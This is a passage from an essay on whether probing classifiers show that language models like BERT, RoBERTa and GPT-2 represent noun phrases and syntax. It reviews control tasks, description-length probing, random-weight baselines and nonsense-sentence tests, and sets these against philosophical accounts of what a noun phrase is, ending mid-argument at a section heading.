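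The same figures show a weakness in the method. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2%, 65.2% and 75.7%. The probe was of the same kind each time and only the states differed, so control accuracy measures the states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more severe form of this problem with a probe that uses a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

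High selectivity shows that the probe used more than a memorised list of words, but it doesn't show what else the probe used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a model "genuinely encodes" the property.

A control can rule out only the shortcut it reproduces, so researchers have to design it for their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a recent example from outside grammar. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position still predicts the labels. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, all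 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs, but not how hard it was to achieve that performance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both together. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation states of a text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

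If both have the same trained probe, sending a label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.5 costs a full bit. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, and the cost of getting it to him has to count. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice proceeds in steps:

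1. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. She and Bob separately train identical probes on those labels.
3. She uses the probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. If the states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a few examples reveal it, and all later labels are cheap. Random labels stay expensive because the probe has to learn them word by word. A second version, the variational code, adds the bits that describe the probe's weights to the bits for the labels.

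Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's control task, with a large network as the probe. These are the results for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, control labels (%) | Length, real labels | Length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
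| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Without a probe, the labels would take over five million bits, so the code for layer 1 is about sixty times shorter. On the input vectors, the probe is more accurate on the meaningless control labels than on the real ones, but the real labels correctly get the shorter description length. Of the ten probe sizes Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, eight gave the wrong result when judged by accuracy, and none did when judged by description length. Their training method for the variational code also removes unneeded units from the probe. Its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75 for the real labels, but kept between 137 and 481 for the control labels.

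### Trained and untrained models

Another way to find out how much comes from the probe is to keep the probe and the labels and take away what the model has learned. Hewitt and Manning and Arps and colleagues both did this with networks that had random weights. Voita and Titov did the same for ELMo, keeping its trained input vectors and randomising the layers above them. One of their tasks was to label phrases, with "noun phrase" among the 30 labels:

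| States | Accuracy (%) | Length, online code | Length, variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 75.9 | 1,149 | 1,181 |
| Layer 1, random weights | 77.6 | 1,081 | 877 |
| Layer 1, trained | 86.4 | 570 | 603 |

Measured with either code, the trained layer makes phrase labels much easier to learn. But the random layer shortens the online code by 6% and the variational code by 26%, so we should not treat description length as a single exact quantity.

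Ray Choudhury and Kalra think that much of the untrained models' success comes from the test data. They removed every test item that a probe could solve by recalling its label from training, and then compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, this lowered a small network probe's score from about 97% to 84% with the trained BERT, and from about 83% to 49% with the random one. On the phrase labels that remained, the trained model scored 71% and the random one 49%. They conclude that ordinary probes can tell trained from untrained models once such items are removed, and they question whether description length is needed for large datasets.

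One of their tasks did not fit this pattern. When a linear probe predicted whether two words in the Penn Treebank are linked, RoBERTa scored 63.9% and its random copy 64.2%. The probe received the average of the two words' vectors, which probably explains the result. A linear score for an average is the average of two separate scores, so the probe could not detect whether the words belonged together. With a network as the probe, RoBERTa scored 86% and the random copy 81%.

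### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the whole attempt to separate the probe's contribution from the model's rests on a confusion. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, R is the activation state, H(T) is our uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. For English parts of speech, they estimate that knowing BERT's state for a word reduces the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23.

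They then prove that BERT's states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. The states can't contain more, because BERT computes them from the sentence alone and processing can't add information about the labels. They also contain no less if different sentences always produce different states, because someone could then in principle work out the sentence from its states. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since two sentences are extremely unlikely to give exactly the same long lists of decimals.

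The argument also applies to an untrained model. A BERT with random weights gives different states for different sentences, so its states also contain all the syntactic information in the text. We therefore can't use the amount of information to distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one that hasn't.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is "no difference" between a probe learning the task and the states encoding the structure. A more accurate probe gives a better estimate of the information, so researchers should use the best probe they can build. They also reject selectivity as a guide, arguing that it penalises memorising, when learning a language partly means memorising words. They interpret the network's mistakes with names like "Systems" as a sign that the probe was too weak.

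Pimentel and colleagues' proof is sound, but it concerns what an ideal reader could extract with unlimited data. A phone book sorted by name contains the same information as one sorted by number, yet only the first lets us find a person's number quickly. Pimentel and colleagues grant that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "ease" properly. The number of layers in a probe is not a good measure of ease, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is large enough. A better candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the model's representations. Trained and random ELMo may contain the same information about phrases, but the code for the phrase labels is about half as long with the trained model.

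Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments also point towards ease of extraction. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's states can't contain less information than fixed word vectors. Yet for parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the impossible results to probes having too little data to extract all the information. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, the estimate was higher for BERT in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most.

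If a grouping counts as present in a model because it is easy to extract, its presence is relative to the system extracting it. A grouping that is easy for a linear probe trained on a million labelled words may be hard for a probe trained on a thousand, or for one that computes a different function. "The states contain a noun-phrase grouping" then means that a certain kind of system could extract it easily. The most important such systems are the model's own later layers, and a separate probe's score cannot show what they extract.

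### Nonsense sentences

A grouping that is easy to read may still depend on meaning rather than syntax, so Arps and colleagues replaced words in their treebank. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) also tried to remove the meaning. They trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences in which invented words such as "povicated" replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, while the grammatical endings and the trees stayed the same.

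They used two probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe, which learns to get the final tree right instead of each distance, lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS, the share of correct links. On BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true distances. Its lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. On GPT-2, it scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a chain that links each word to the next.

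Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the fault may lie with the probes, which were trained on normal text and could use meaning to predict the trees. They add that even a perfect score would show less than it seems to. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others. With directions and Universal Dependencies labels, there are over a billion.

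Invented words pose a separate problem because the model has never seen them. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak instead used real words that rarely occur together, turning "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" into "The desk considered the sincerest airplane". The structural probe's UUAS on BERT fell from 76.4% to 52.4% over 500 sentences. On 68 sentences whose structure two human raters judged unchanged, it fell from 78.2% to 56.6%. Accuracy fell more on links between two content words than on links between a content word and a function word such as "the". For comparison, a baseline that simply links each word to the next, and so would score the same on sense and nonsense, reached 48.9% in Hewitt and Manning's tests on the same newspaper text, though on a different sample.

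Arps and colleagues replaced words in both the training and the test sentences and found a loss of only about ten points. The comparison isn't exact, because they probed for phrases in RoBERTa, but the result supports Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's suspicion. A probe trained on sensible text learns to rely on meaning, while one trained on nonsense has to use the other information in the states, and there is a good deal of it.

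Some reported drops in probe scores come from damaged test sentences rather than from the probe or the model. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced up to three words per sentence with supposed synonyms and recorded the worst result among several attempts. They found that scores for BERT were as brittle as scores for older vectors that ignore context. But their method turned "Drs. Ali work wonders" into "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which has lost its verb, so no probe should recover the original tree from it.

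Nonsense sentences still contain another kind of cue. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish syntactic structure from the devices that signal it, such as word order, function words and endings. English marks the subject in "the dog chased the cat" mainly by its position, while Finnish uses case endings and allows the order to vary. An English nonsense sentence keeps both the order and the endings, so a probe that succeeds on it may be detecting those devices rather than the structure they signal.

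### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested for such cues in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained structural and Polar Probes on the states of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large for ordinary English sentences. Then they generated 80,000 test sentences, varying one factor at a time, and checked whether the probe linked the subject to its verb.

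The experiments varied distance alone by putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A separation of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. They varied depth by nesting clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". Greater depth also lowered accuracy, and in ordinary text the probes did no better than raw activations on links ten levels down. When the two factors conflicted, distance had the larger effect. "Fox" and "protects" form the deepest pair in the nested sentence but are adjacent, and the probe found such inner pairs more reliably than the outer ones.

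The Polar Probe's most revealing errors came when a noun stood between the subject and the verb. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and most of its trees were wrong. It did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, and worse again when the verb had the wrong form. The effect was somewhat weaker in BERT, which also uses the words to the right. The subject is the whole phrase "the mouse by the cat", so a tree that links "cat" to the verb splits that phrase. Someone who relied on the probe would therefore recover short noun phrases well but miss many of the longer ones.

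The probe may create the bias towards neighbours. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, so a probe can reduce its error by favouring short links whatever the model has computed. Diego-Simón and colleagues name this as a likely cause, but also allow that the model may encode syntax in a curved form that no linear probe can capture, or may get some sentences wrong. Training probes on sentences with many long links would help distinguish between these explanations.

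A word's predictability made little difference. They measured predictability by surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the word after the preceding text. They took the result to suggest that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep links. The nonsense tests give little support to that prediction. An unexpected word in a real sentence usually still fits its neighbours in meaning, whereas almost none of the words in "the desk considered the sincerest airplane" do.

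Suppose a probe for noun phrases passed all these tests: it was selective, needed few bits, failed on an untrained model, and worked on nonsense and across long distances. We could then say that the grouping is in the activations rather than created by the probe, and that training put it there in an easily readable form. But random labels, random weights and random words are all crude alternatives to "noun phrase", so beating them does not show that the grouping is the linguist's category or that the model uses it.

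## What a noun phrase is

Before we can claim that a class of activation states is the linguist's category of noun phrases, or stands for it, we have to decide what kind of thing a noun phrase is. Annotators can label the noun phrases in a treebank without deciding this. Some linguists and philosophers define noun phrases as a class of interchangeable expressions, others as structures in the speaker's mind, and others as abstract objects, like numbers.

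### Expressions that can replace one another

Before the mid-1950s, most American linguists started from speech. They cut utterances into segments, classified the segments, and built up from sounds to words, phrases and sentences (Adger, 2021, *What are Linguistic Representations?*). In *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951), Zellig Harris classified expressions by their distribution, meaning the contexts in which they occur. On this approach, "the dog" and "a cat" belong to the same class because either can fill the gap in "___ slept".

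We can make the idea exact. Let L be the set of all sentences of a language, and let a context be a pair of strings (l, r), either of which may be empty. Two expressions u and v are equivalent when, for every context,

lur is in L if and only if lvr is in L

In other words, every context accepts both expressions or neither. This is an equivalence relation for the same reason that having the same probe label is one. Two expressions are equivalent when the sets of contexts that accept them are identical.

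| Expression | ___ slept | ___ sleeps | We saw ___ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | yes | yes | yes |
| a cat | yes | yes | yes |
| the dogs | yes | no | yes |
| she | yes | yes | no |
| her | no | no | yes |

All five expressions are noun phrases, but these three contexts already divide them into four classes. "The dog" and "the dogs" are in different classes because only "the dog" can stand before "sleeps". A further context separates "the dog" from "a cat", since "What a cat!" is English and "What the dog!" isn't. The definition therefore produces many small classes, none of which contains all noun phrases.

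We could relax the definition so that two expressions count as equivalent if both fit at least one context. In the table, "she" would then be equivalent to "the dog" (both fit "___ slept") and "the dog" to "her" (both fit "We saw ___"), but "she" and "her" share no context. The relaxed relation therefore isn't transitive, so it doesn't define classes. A linguist can get the traditional category by ignoring differences of number and case and merging the small classes that the original definition produces. But that definition treats all contexts alike, so the linguist needs some other reason to ignore those differences and keep the rest.

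A substitution class contains strings, so no class of model states can be one. At most, the two can correspond, so that a state falls into the probe's class whenever its word belongs to an expression in the linguist's class. Even this is difficult, because one string can have different analyses in different sentences. "The old man" is a noun phrase in "The old man slept", but not in "The old man the boats", an example that Adger uses. There "the old" is the noun phrase and "man" is the verb. BERT can give these three words different states in the two sentences, but GPT-2 and Llama can't, because they don't use later words and the sentences are identical up to and including "man".

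Language models seem well suited to the distributional account, since they learn about expressions from the contexts in which they occur, but they assign probabilities to texts instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. We could call two expressions equivalent for a model when it gives them exactly the same probability in every context, but hardly any two expressions would qualify. If we accept nearly equal probabilities instead, the relation is again not transitive, and the boundaries between groups of similar expressions would be partly our own choice.

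### Structures that a grammar generates

In generative linguistics, the research programme that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, noun phrases are parts of the structures that a speaker's grammar builds. This grammar is a system of rules in the speaker's mind, and speakers can't state most of them.

These structures can't just be strings of words. Collins (2026) points out in *Use/Mention and Another Hot Mess* that the string "mad dogs and Englishmen" has two structures. In one, "mad" applies to both the dogs and the Englishmen, and in the other, "mad dogs" is a smaller noun phrase.

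Generative linguists also posit noun phrases that nobody pronounces. In "The men wanted to leave by themselves", the clause "to leave by themselves" has no audible subject. Yet "themselves" normally has to refer back to a subject in its own clause, which is why it refers to the women in "The men wanted the women to leave by themselves". The standard solution is a silent pronoun, PRO, which is the subject of "to leave" and refers to the men. Collins acknowledges that PRO is controversial, but expects any rival analysis to raise the same philosophical issues.

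If PRO exists, a probe that labels words can't classify it. PRO has no word and therefore no token, so the model computes no activation state for it, though the states of neighbouring words may carry information about it. Ordinary noun phrases don't match single states either, since "the old dog" is one phrase but at least three tokens. To identify the generative linguist's noun phrases in a model, we would have to look for an arrangement of several states and the processing that relates them.

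Generative linguists call their structures "representations", but many don't mean that the structures represent anything. Adger traces this usage to *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, which Chomsky wrote in 1955. For earlier linguists, a representation was a description of an utterance. Chomsky kept the word but made each level of description a separate system of symbols and rules, and added rules to convert structures from one level to another. The p sounds in "pill" and "spill", for example, have the same symbol at one level and different symbols at the next, because English speakers release a puff of air after the first p but not after the second. At the level of syntax, the symbols no longer describe physical properties of the utterance.

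In a passage from 2000 that Adger quotes, Chomsky says that we should not understand "representation" relationally, as "representation of". A representation in the relational sense is about something, as a portrait is of a sitter. On Chomsky's reading, having a syntactic representation is more like having a shape. It is a fact about how the speaker's mind is organised, and the structure does not have to be about anything.

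### Rey's argument that noun phrases are an illusion

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts most of Chomsky's linguistics but rejects this reading of "representation". He holds that speakers have mental states about noun phrases even though noun phrases don't exist. In *Conventions, Intuitions and Linguistic Inexistents* (2006), he calls this position "Folieism" and describes words and phrases as a very stable perceptual illusion.

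In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, Rey argues that the sound waves speakers produce contain nothing that corresponds to the words and phrases we hear. He argues that these aren't in the brain either, since we hear words as sounds that someone makes in the outside world. Placing them in the brain, he thinks, confuses a thing with its representation, like confusing dogs with the word "dogs". According to Rey, Chomsky makes this mistake when he describes voicing, a feature of speech sounds, both as a property of a sound and as something in the brain.

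Rey compares a noun phrase to the Kanizsa triangle. Three black discs with wedges cut out of them make us see a white triangle, although there is no triangle on the page or in the viewer's head, only a representation of one. On this view, a noun phrase is also something that is represented but doesn't exist.

Rey argues that linguists should keep the idea that the states are about something, even if that thing doesn't exist. His main reason is that we can hear, say and think the same phrase, so the mental systems for these tasks need a "common coin". The ear and brain can respond directly to physical properties such as loudness, but being a noun phrase is not a physical property of a sound. Rey concludes that we can be sensitive to noun phrases only by representing sounds as noun phrases.

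The philosopher Michael Devitt, who holds that linguistic entities exist outside the mind, objected that communication would then depend on miraculous guesses. Rey answers that people are built alike, so listeners usually construct the phrase the speaker intended. Barber (2006), in *Testimony and Illusion*, grants that communication would work just as well if everyone made the same mistake, but tries to rule out this possibility on other grounds. Stainton and Viger (2021), in *Troubles with Rey's Linguistic Eliminativism*, object that Rey makes linguistics a kind of pretence and that his view has unwelcome social and ethical consequences. The view may have such consequences, but they don't show that noun phrases exist.

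A harder problem is how a state could come to be about noun phrases. Dupre, in a review of Rey's 2020 book *Representation of Language*, notes that the usual explanations start from what causes a state, but noun phrases can't cause anything if they don't exist. We might appeal instead to what would cause the state if they did exist. That works for perfect cubes, since we can imagine meeting one, but it is much less clear what the world would have to be like for the sound of a sentence to contain its grammatical structure. The remaining option is that the state's role in the speaker's mental processing determines what it is about. Dupre replies that the processing would then provide the whole explanation, so saying that the state also represents a noun phrase would add nothing to it.

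If Rey is right, noun phrases can't be classes of model states or brain states. Model states could still represent noun phrases, but they would have to be about them, and belonging to an equivalence class isn't enough to make them so. The objection that a probe has found "only an equivalence class" is then serious, and anyone who claims that the model represents noun phrases needs a theory of content to answer it.

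### Adger's reply

Adger, a generative linguist, thinks that Rey has misunderstood what the theory is about. Rey warns that something can be "in the mind" without being in the brain. People have ghosts in mind when they think about them, but no brain contains a ghost. Adger accepts this for ghosts, but denies that ordinary speakers think about noun phrases in the same way, though linguists do. In Adger's view, a speaker who understands "the dog slept" has a mental state that has a noun phrase as a component. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Adger writes that such a state involves the linguistic element but "is not about" it.

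In Adger's account, "NP" in a linguist's tree stands for a noun phrase, and the noun phrase itself is a configuration of the speaker's brain, described at an abstract level. Chemists likewise use "H" to stand for hydrogen, but hydrogen isn't a symbol for anything, and two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom aren't "about" water. Linguists don't need to know yet how the brain realises these structures, just as chemists could use the idea of a bond before physicists explained it.

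To show that explanations in linguistics don't require aboutness, Adger works through a sentence that English speakers reject, "Which woman did you wonder when left?" Its intended meaning is clear enough: for which woman did you wonder when she left? In outline, the explanation goes as follows:

1. The listener's ear and brain convert the sound into features that distinguish one speech sound from another.
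2. These features connect to stored words, which also have syntactic features. "Wonder", for instance, requires a subject and a clause.
3. The grammar tries to build a structure from the words in the order heard. "Which woman" would have to occupy two positions, one at the front of the sentence and one as the subject of "left".
4. The grammar doesn't allow this link, because it crosses the boundary of a clause whose edge is already occupied by "when". The listener ends up without a well-formed structure and finds the sentence unacceptable.

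These steps don't depend on what a state is about. For the first step, Adger cites a 2013 experiment by Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues on premature babies. Language areas of the babies' brains responded strongly to the difference between b and g, but not to the difference between male and female voices, which is acoustically much larger. Rats showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that human brains are built to pick out certain speech sounds, but it isn't evidence about noun phrases. Adger admits that much less is known about syntactic features. The draft suggests that children have some of these features from birth, and a learning mechanism that connects the features to distributional patterns in what they hear.

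Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Representation of Language*, another review of Rey's book, questions whether the mental systems need to share a content. Syntactic structures are hierarchical, while speech is a sequence, and linguists have proposed procedures that convert one into the other. If such a procedure is reliable, the two systems will seem to share a content even though each has only its own structures. The review suggests that talk of a shared phrase may be a convenient way for theorists to describe this conversion.

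Rey has therefore not shown that linguistics needs states that are about noun phrases. Adger's alternative is coherent, but it relies on brain configurations that nobody has yet identified.

### Collins on descriptions without matching parts

Collins agrees with Adger that linguistic structures aren't about anything, but makes a weaker claim about what is in the brain. It makes no difference whether linguists write a structure with brackets or as a tree, because "the notation is ours, not theirs". According to Collins, states of the speaker make the linguist's descriptions true, but those states needn't have parts that match the parts of the descriptions.

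Fiction works in a similar way. Sherlock Holmes and Donald Duck don't exist, but stories and films make it true that Holmes is smarter. In the linguistic case, facts about the brain play this role, and we don't yet know what they are. Collins's *Representations without Representa* had earlier revived a device of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used hyphens to avoid implying that the thing represented exists. A "unicorn-picture" is a kind of picture, and there need be no unicorn for it to depict. A "noun-phrase-representation" would likewise be a kind of mental state.

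If a noun phrase is a component of a mental state, as Adger holds, a model with noun phrases should have components that play the same role. If Collins is right, "this system assigns a noun phrase here" could be true of a model that has no separate class of noun-phrase states. Collins's standard is easier to meet than Adger's because it doesn't require such a class, but it is harder to test because neither a failed probe nor a successful one would settle whether the description is true.

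### Abstract objects

In *Language and Other Abstract Objects* (1981), Jerrold Katz argued that linguistics is about sentences and phrases, not minds. He separated a language from a speaker's knowledge of it and compared linguistics to arithmetic, which is about numbers. We don't learn what seven is by studying how people calculate. For Katz, sentences and phrases are neither mental nor physical and have no location in space or time. Philosophers call this position Platonism. One attraction of it is that English has infinitely many sentences, more than any brain could store or any group of speakers could utter.

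If Katz is right, no model state or class of states can be a noun phrase, and neither can any brain state. But a state can stand for something without being it. A pocket calculator's internal state can stand for the number seven because the calculator changes its states in ways that match addition and multiplication. For model states to stand for noun phrases, the model's processing would similarly have to match the relations among phrases. For example, combining the states for "the" and "dog" should produce a state that the model processes like its states for other noun phrases. A probe trained on separate words doesn't test whether this happens.

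The usual objection to Platonism is that abstract objects have no effects, so it is hard to explain how a child could learn about them. The same problem arises for a model trained on text. A Platonist can reply that we also know about numbers without being affected by them, but that knowledge is hard to explain for the same reason.

### Whether brains and models can share an abstraction

If Adger is right, a human noun phrase is an abstraction over internal states. When two people hear "the old dog", their brain activity differs in detail, but a linguist ignores those differences and says that both have the same structure. This groups their brain states into an equivalence class. A critic who accepts Adger's account can't object that a model's noun phrase is only an equivalence class, because the human one is too, but can still object that it is the wrong class.

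The case for a shared abstraction begins with the fact that Adger's account doesn't specify whether syntax depends on properties of neurons, structures inside cells or electrical oscillations. If the same description could apply to any of these, we need a reason why it couldn't apply to the vectors in a transformer.

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models can capture the "modal structure" of language, which includes facts about what is possible, impossible or likely in it. A scientific model can do this without reproducing the mechanism. Newton's theory, for example, predicts the orbits of the planets well but doesn't explain how gravity travels through space.

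Their evidence includes a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues, who trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. After a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". The network was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time with as many as four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. We would expect this kind of success from a system that groups words into phrases. But Linzen and colleagues trained the network specifically for this task, so the result shows that a network can learn the pattern, and doesn't show that ordinary language models do.

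A scientific model can also capture a structure without having it, just as a good model of the solar system contains no planets. Ladyman and Nefdt treat language models as scientific models, and they expect them to reach their results by different mechanisms from ours. Their argument could therefore be entirely right even if no model state fits Adger's description.

A second argument against a shared abstraction concerns the text that models learn from. In a 2021 article discussed by Ladyman and Nefdt, Dupre argues that text is not just the output of a grammar with some noise added. People write "Met Poppy at the office", without a subject, and they never write most of the sentences that their grammar allows, such as those with a thousand repetitions of "very". A system could therefore predict text very well with structures unlike those of the grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that text must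 still contain some evidence of grammar, or most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to language. That seems right, but such evidence doesn't guarantee that a model ends up with the same kind of structures as the grammar.

Critics also argue that language models are too flexible. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that one could train them on unacceptable constructions as easily as on acceptable ones, whereas human children can't learn just any system of symbols. Ladyman and Nefdt cite contrary evidence from Kallini and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a small GPT-2 model on versions of English altered to break the patterns of human languages. The model had more trouble learning these than normal English. This is evidence against the claim that language models learn every system equally easily, but it doesn't show that models and children have the same limits,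 or have them for the same reasons.

The strength of these objections depends on how much we include in the abstraction. If it includes only which words go together and where those groups can occur, brains and models could easily share it, and the probing results for phrases are some evidence that they do. But this is close to the distributional category, which we could define without mentioning minds.

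Adger's abstraction includes much more. Adger uses "representation" to mean a structure defined by the computational mechanisms of generative grammar. Those mechanisms can combine phrases without limit, put one phrase in two positions at once, and rule out "Which woman did you wonder when left?" A model state would have to take part in similar operations to fit the same description, and a probe's accuracy can't establish that it does.

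## Why "the model represents noun phrases" may have no single meaning

Researchers who report that a language model represents syntax rarely say what they think syntax is. For example, Diego-Simón and colleagues write in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that the models' activations "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists". Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether those structures exist in texts, in brains, outside space and time, or not at all, so the sentence can have several incompatible meanings.

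Tommi Buder-Gröndahl makes this ambiguity the main objection to BERTology in "The ambiguity of BERTology", published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The article is about structural descriptions, the analyses a linguistic theory assigns to sentences, such as phrase-structure trees and dependency trees. Buder-Gröndahl distinguishes six readings of "linguistic representation" and concludes that none applies straightforwardly to language models. In a summary for a talk, Buder-Gröndahl adds that finding a middle ground between the trivially true and trivially false readings "turns out to be more difficult than expected".

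The readings fall into two groups of three because philosophers and linguists use "representation" differently. Philosophers usually distinguish a vehicle, the state that represents, from its content, what the state is about. On a road sign that warns of deer, the vehicle is painted metal and the content concerns deer. In one group of readings, the model's states are about noun phrases, while in the other, noun phrases are the vehicles themselves or properties of them. The division and the count of six are Buder-Gröndahl's. The definitions below are a reconstruction from people who hold something like each view, and one could draw the lines within each group differently.

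### Noun phrases as what the states are about

Michael Devitt holds that noun phrases exist outside the mind. The sounds and marks that speakers produce have grammatical properties as well as physical ones. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, similarly argues that linguists should study both language as an external, social entity and the mental processes of speakers. On this reading, RoBERTa's state for "dog" in "The old dog slept" represents a noun phrase if it is about the first three words and how they form a unit. A probe would then detect how the model classifies part of its input.

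It is natural to say that a system that processes text represents noun phrases. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the worry that many models have no direct contact with anything beyond language. On Devitt's view, noun phrases are in the text that the model receives, so the worry is less serious for them than for dogs. But if noun phrases are abstract objects, as Katz thought, they aren't in the text either, and the worry applies to them too.

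Rey agrees that the model's states are about noun phrases but denies that noun phrases exist. On this reading, annotators who label "the old dog" as a noun phrase are reporting an illusion that English speakers share, not a fact about the text, and the probe's accuracy measures how closely the model's states follow that illusion. When the probe's labels differ from the annotators' on one word in eleven, we can say at most that the model's states don't follow the illusion for those words, not that the model has got the text wrong.

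A third way for states to be about noun phrases comes from Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, which concerns the brain. Egan holds that the states and their effects are real, but that what the states are about depends on what the theorist is trying to explain. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. Calling the bend a representation of temperature makes it easier to understand why the heating switches off, but the strip would switch it off however we described the bend. If we extend the account to RoBERTa, "noun phrase" is the right name for a class of states when it helps us explain how RoBERTa processes text.

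### Noun phrases as the states themselves

Chomsky and many other generative linguists treat syntactic structure as a property of mental states themselves, not of what those states represent. On the strictest version of this view, a noun phrase is part of a state of the human language faculty. A transformer doesn't have that faculty, so it can't contain a noun phrase in this sense. Even a perfectly accurate probe would show only that the model contains something that corresponds to a noun phrase.

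Adger describes linguistic representations more abstractly, as "abstractions of brain states". If we apply this description to RoBERTa's states instead of a brain's, the model has noun phrases only if its states take part in the right grammatical operations. For example, it would have to treat "she" and "the old man in the park" alike when producing a verb form, even though they share no words. Measuring a probe's accuracy doesn't test whether the model does this.

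The remaining reading, which we can call the sorting reading, is implicit in much of the work on probing. On this reading, a state has the structure of a noun phrase if a suitable map takes it to the label "noun phrase". The paper introducing the Polar Probe comes close to this when it defines a representation as information that can be read out linearly. On the sorting reading, the noun phrase in RoBERTa is an equivalence class of activation states, and a state belongs to the class only because of the label the probe gives it.

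### The argument step by step

We can reconstruct Buder-Gröndahl's argument as follows:

1. "The model represents noun phrases" means either that its states are about noun phrases or that noun phrases are properties of its states.
2. There are three versions of each, and no others.
3. Some versions are false of every language model, whatever a probe finds.
4. Other versions are true of every language model, whatever a probe finds.
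5. If a claim is true or false whatever a probe finds, a probing experiment can't support it or count against it.
6. No remaining version specifies clearly what a probe would have to find.

It follows that probing results don't support the claim that a model represents noun phrases, unless researchers first give that claim a better meaning.

The third and fourth steps need some care, because several of the readings can be true or false, depending largely on how demanding we make them.

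| Reading | Makes the claim false of every language model | Makes it true of every language model |
|---|---|---|
| Devitt | Only members of a community of speakers can have states about its phrases | Carrying information about a phrase is enough |
| Rey | Only a mind that perceives sounds as phrases can have the illusion | (no obvious version) |
| Egan | (no obvious version) | Any label that a researcher finds helpful is correct |
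| Chomsky | A noun phrase is a state of the human language faculty | (no obvious version) |
| Adger | The structures are abstractions of brain states only | Any grouping with the right members has the structure |
| Sorting | (no obvious version) | Some map gives the state the right label |

On Devitt's reading, whether a model represents noun phrases depends on what it takes for a state to be about a phrase. According to Pimentel and colleagues' proof, even the states of an untrained BERT contain all the syntactic information in a sentence, so if carrying information is enough, a model that has learned nothing represents noun phrases. If the model must instead take part in the conventions of English, critics can reject the claim without examining any states.

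Adger's reading has a similar problem. No model qualifies if the structures must be in a brain. If we drop that requirement and also the requirement that the structures take part in grammatical operations, only a grouping remains, which is the sorting reading. The informative versions lie between these two, but we have to choose how many of the operations to keep, and we can't determine that from the linguist's theory or the probe.

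### How the equivalence class makes the claim trivial

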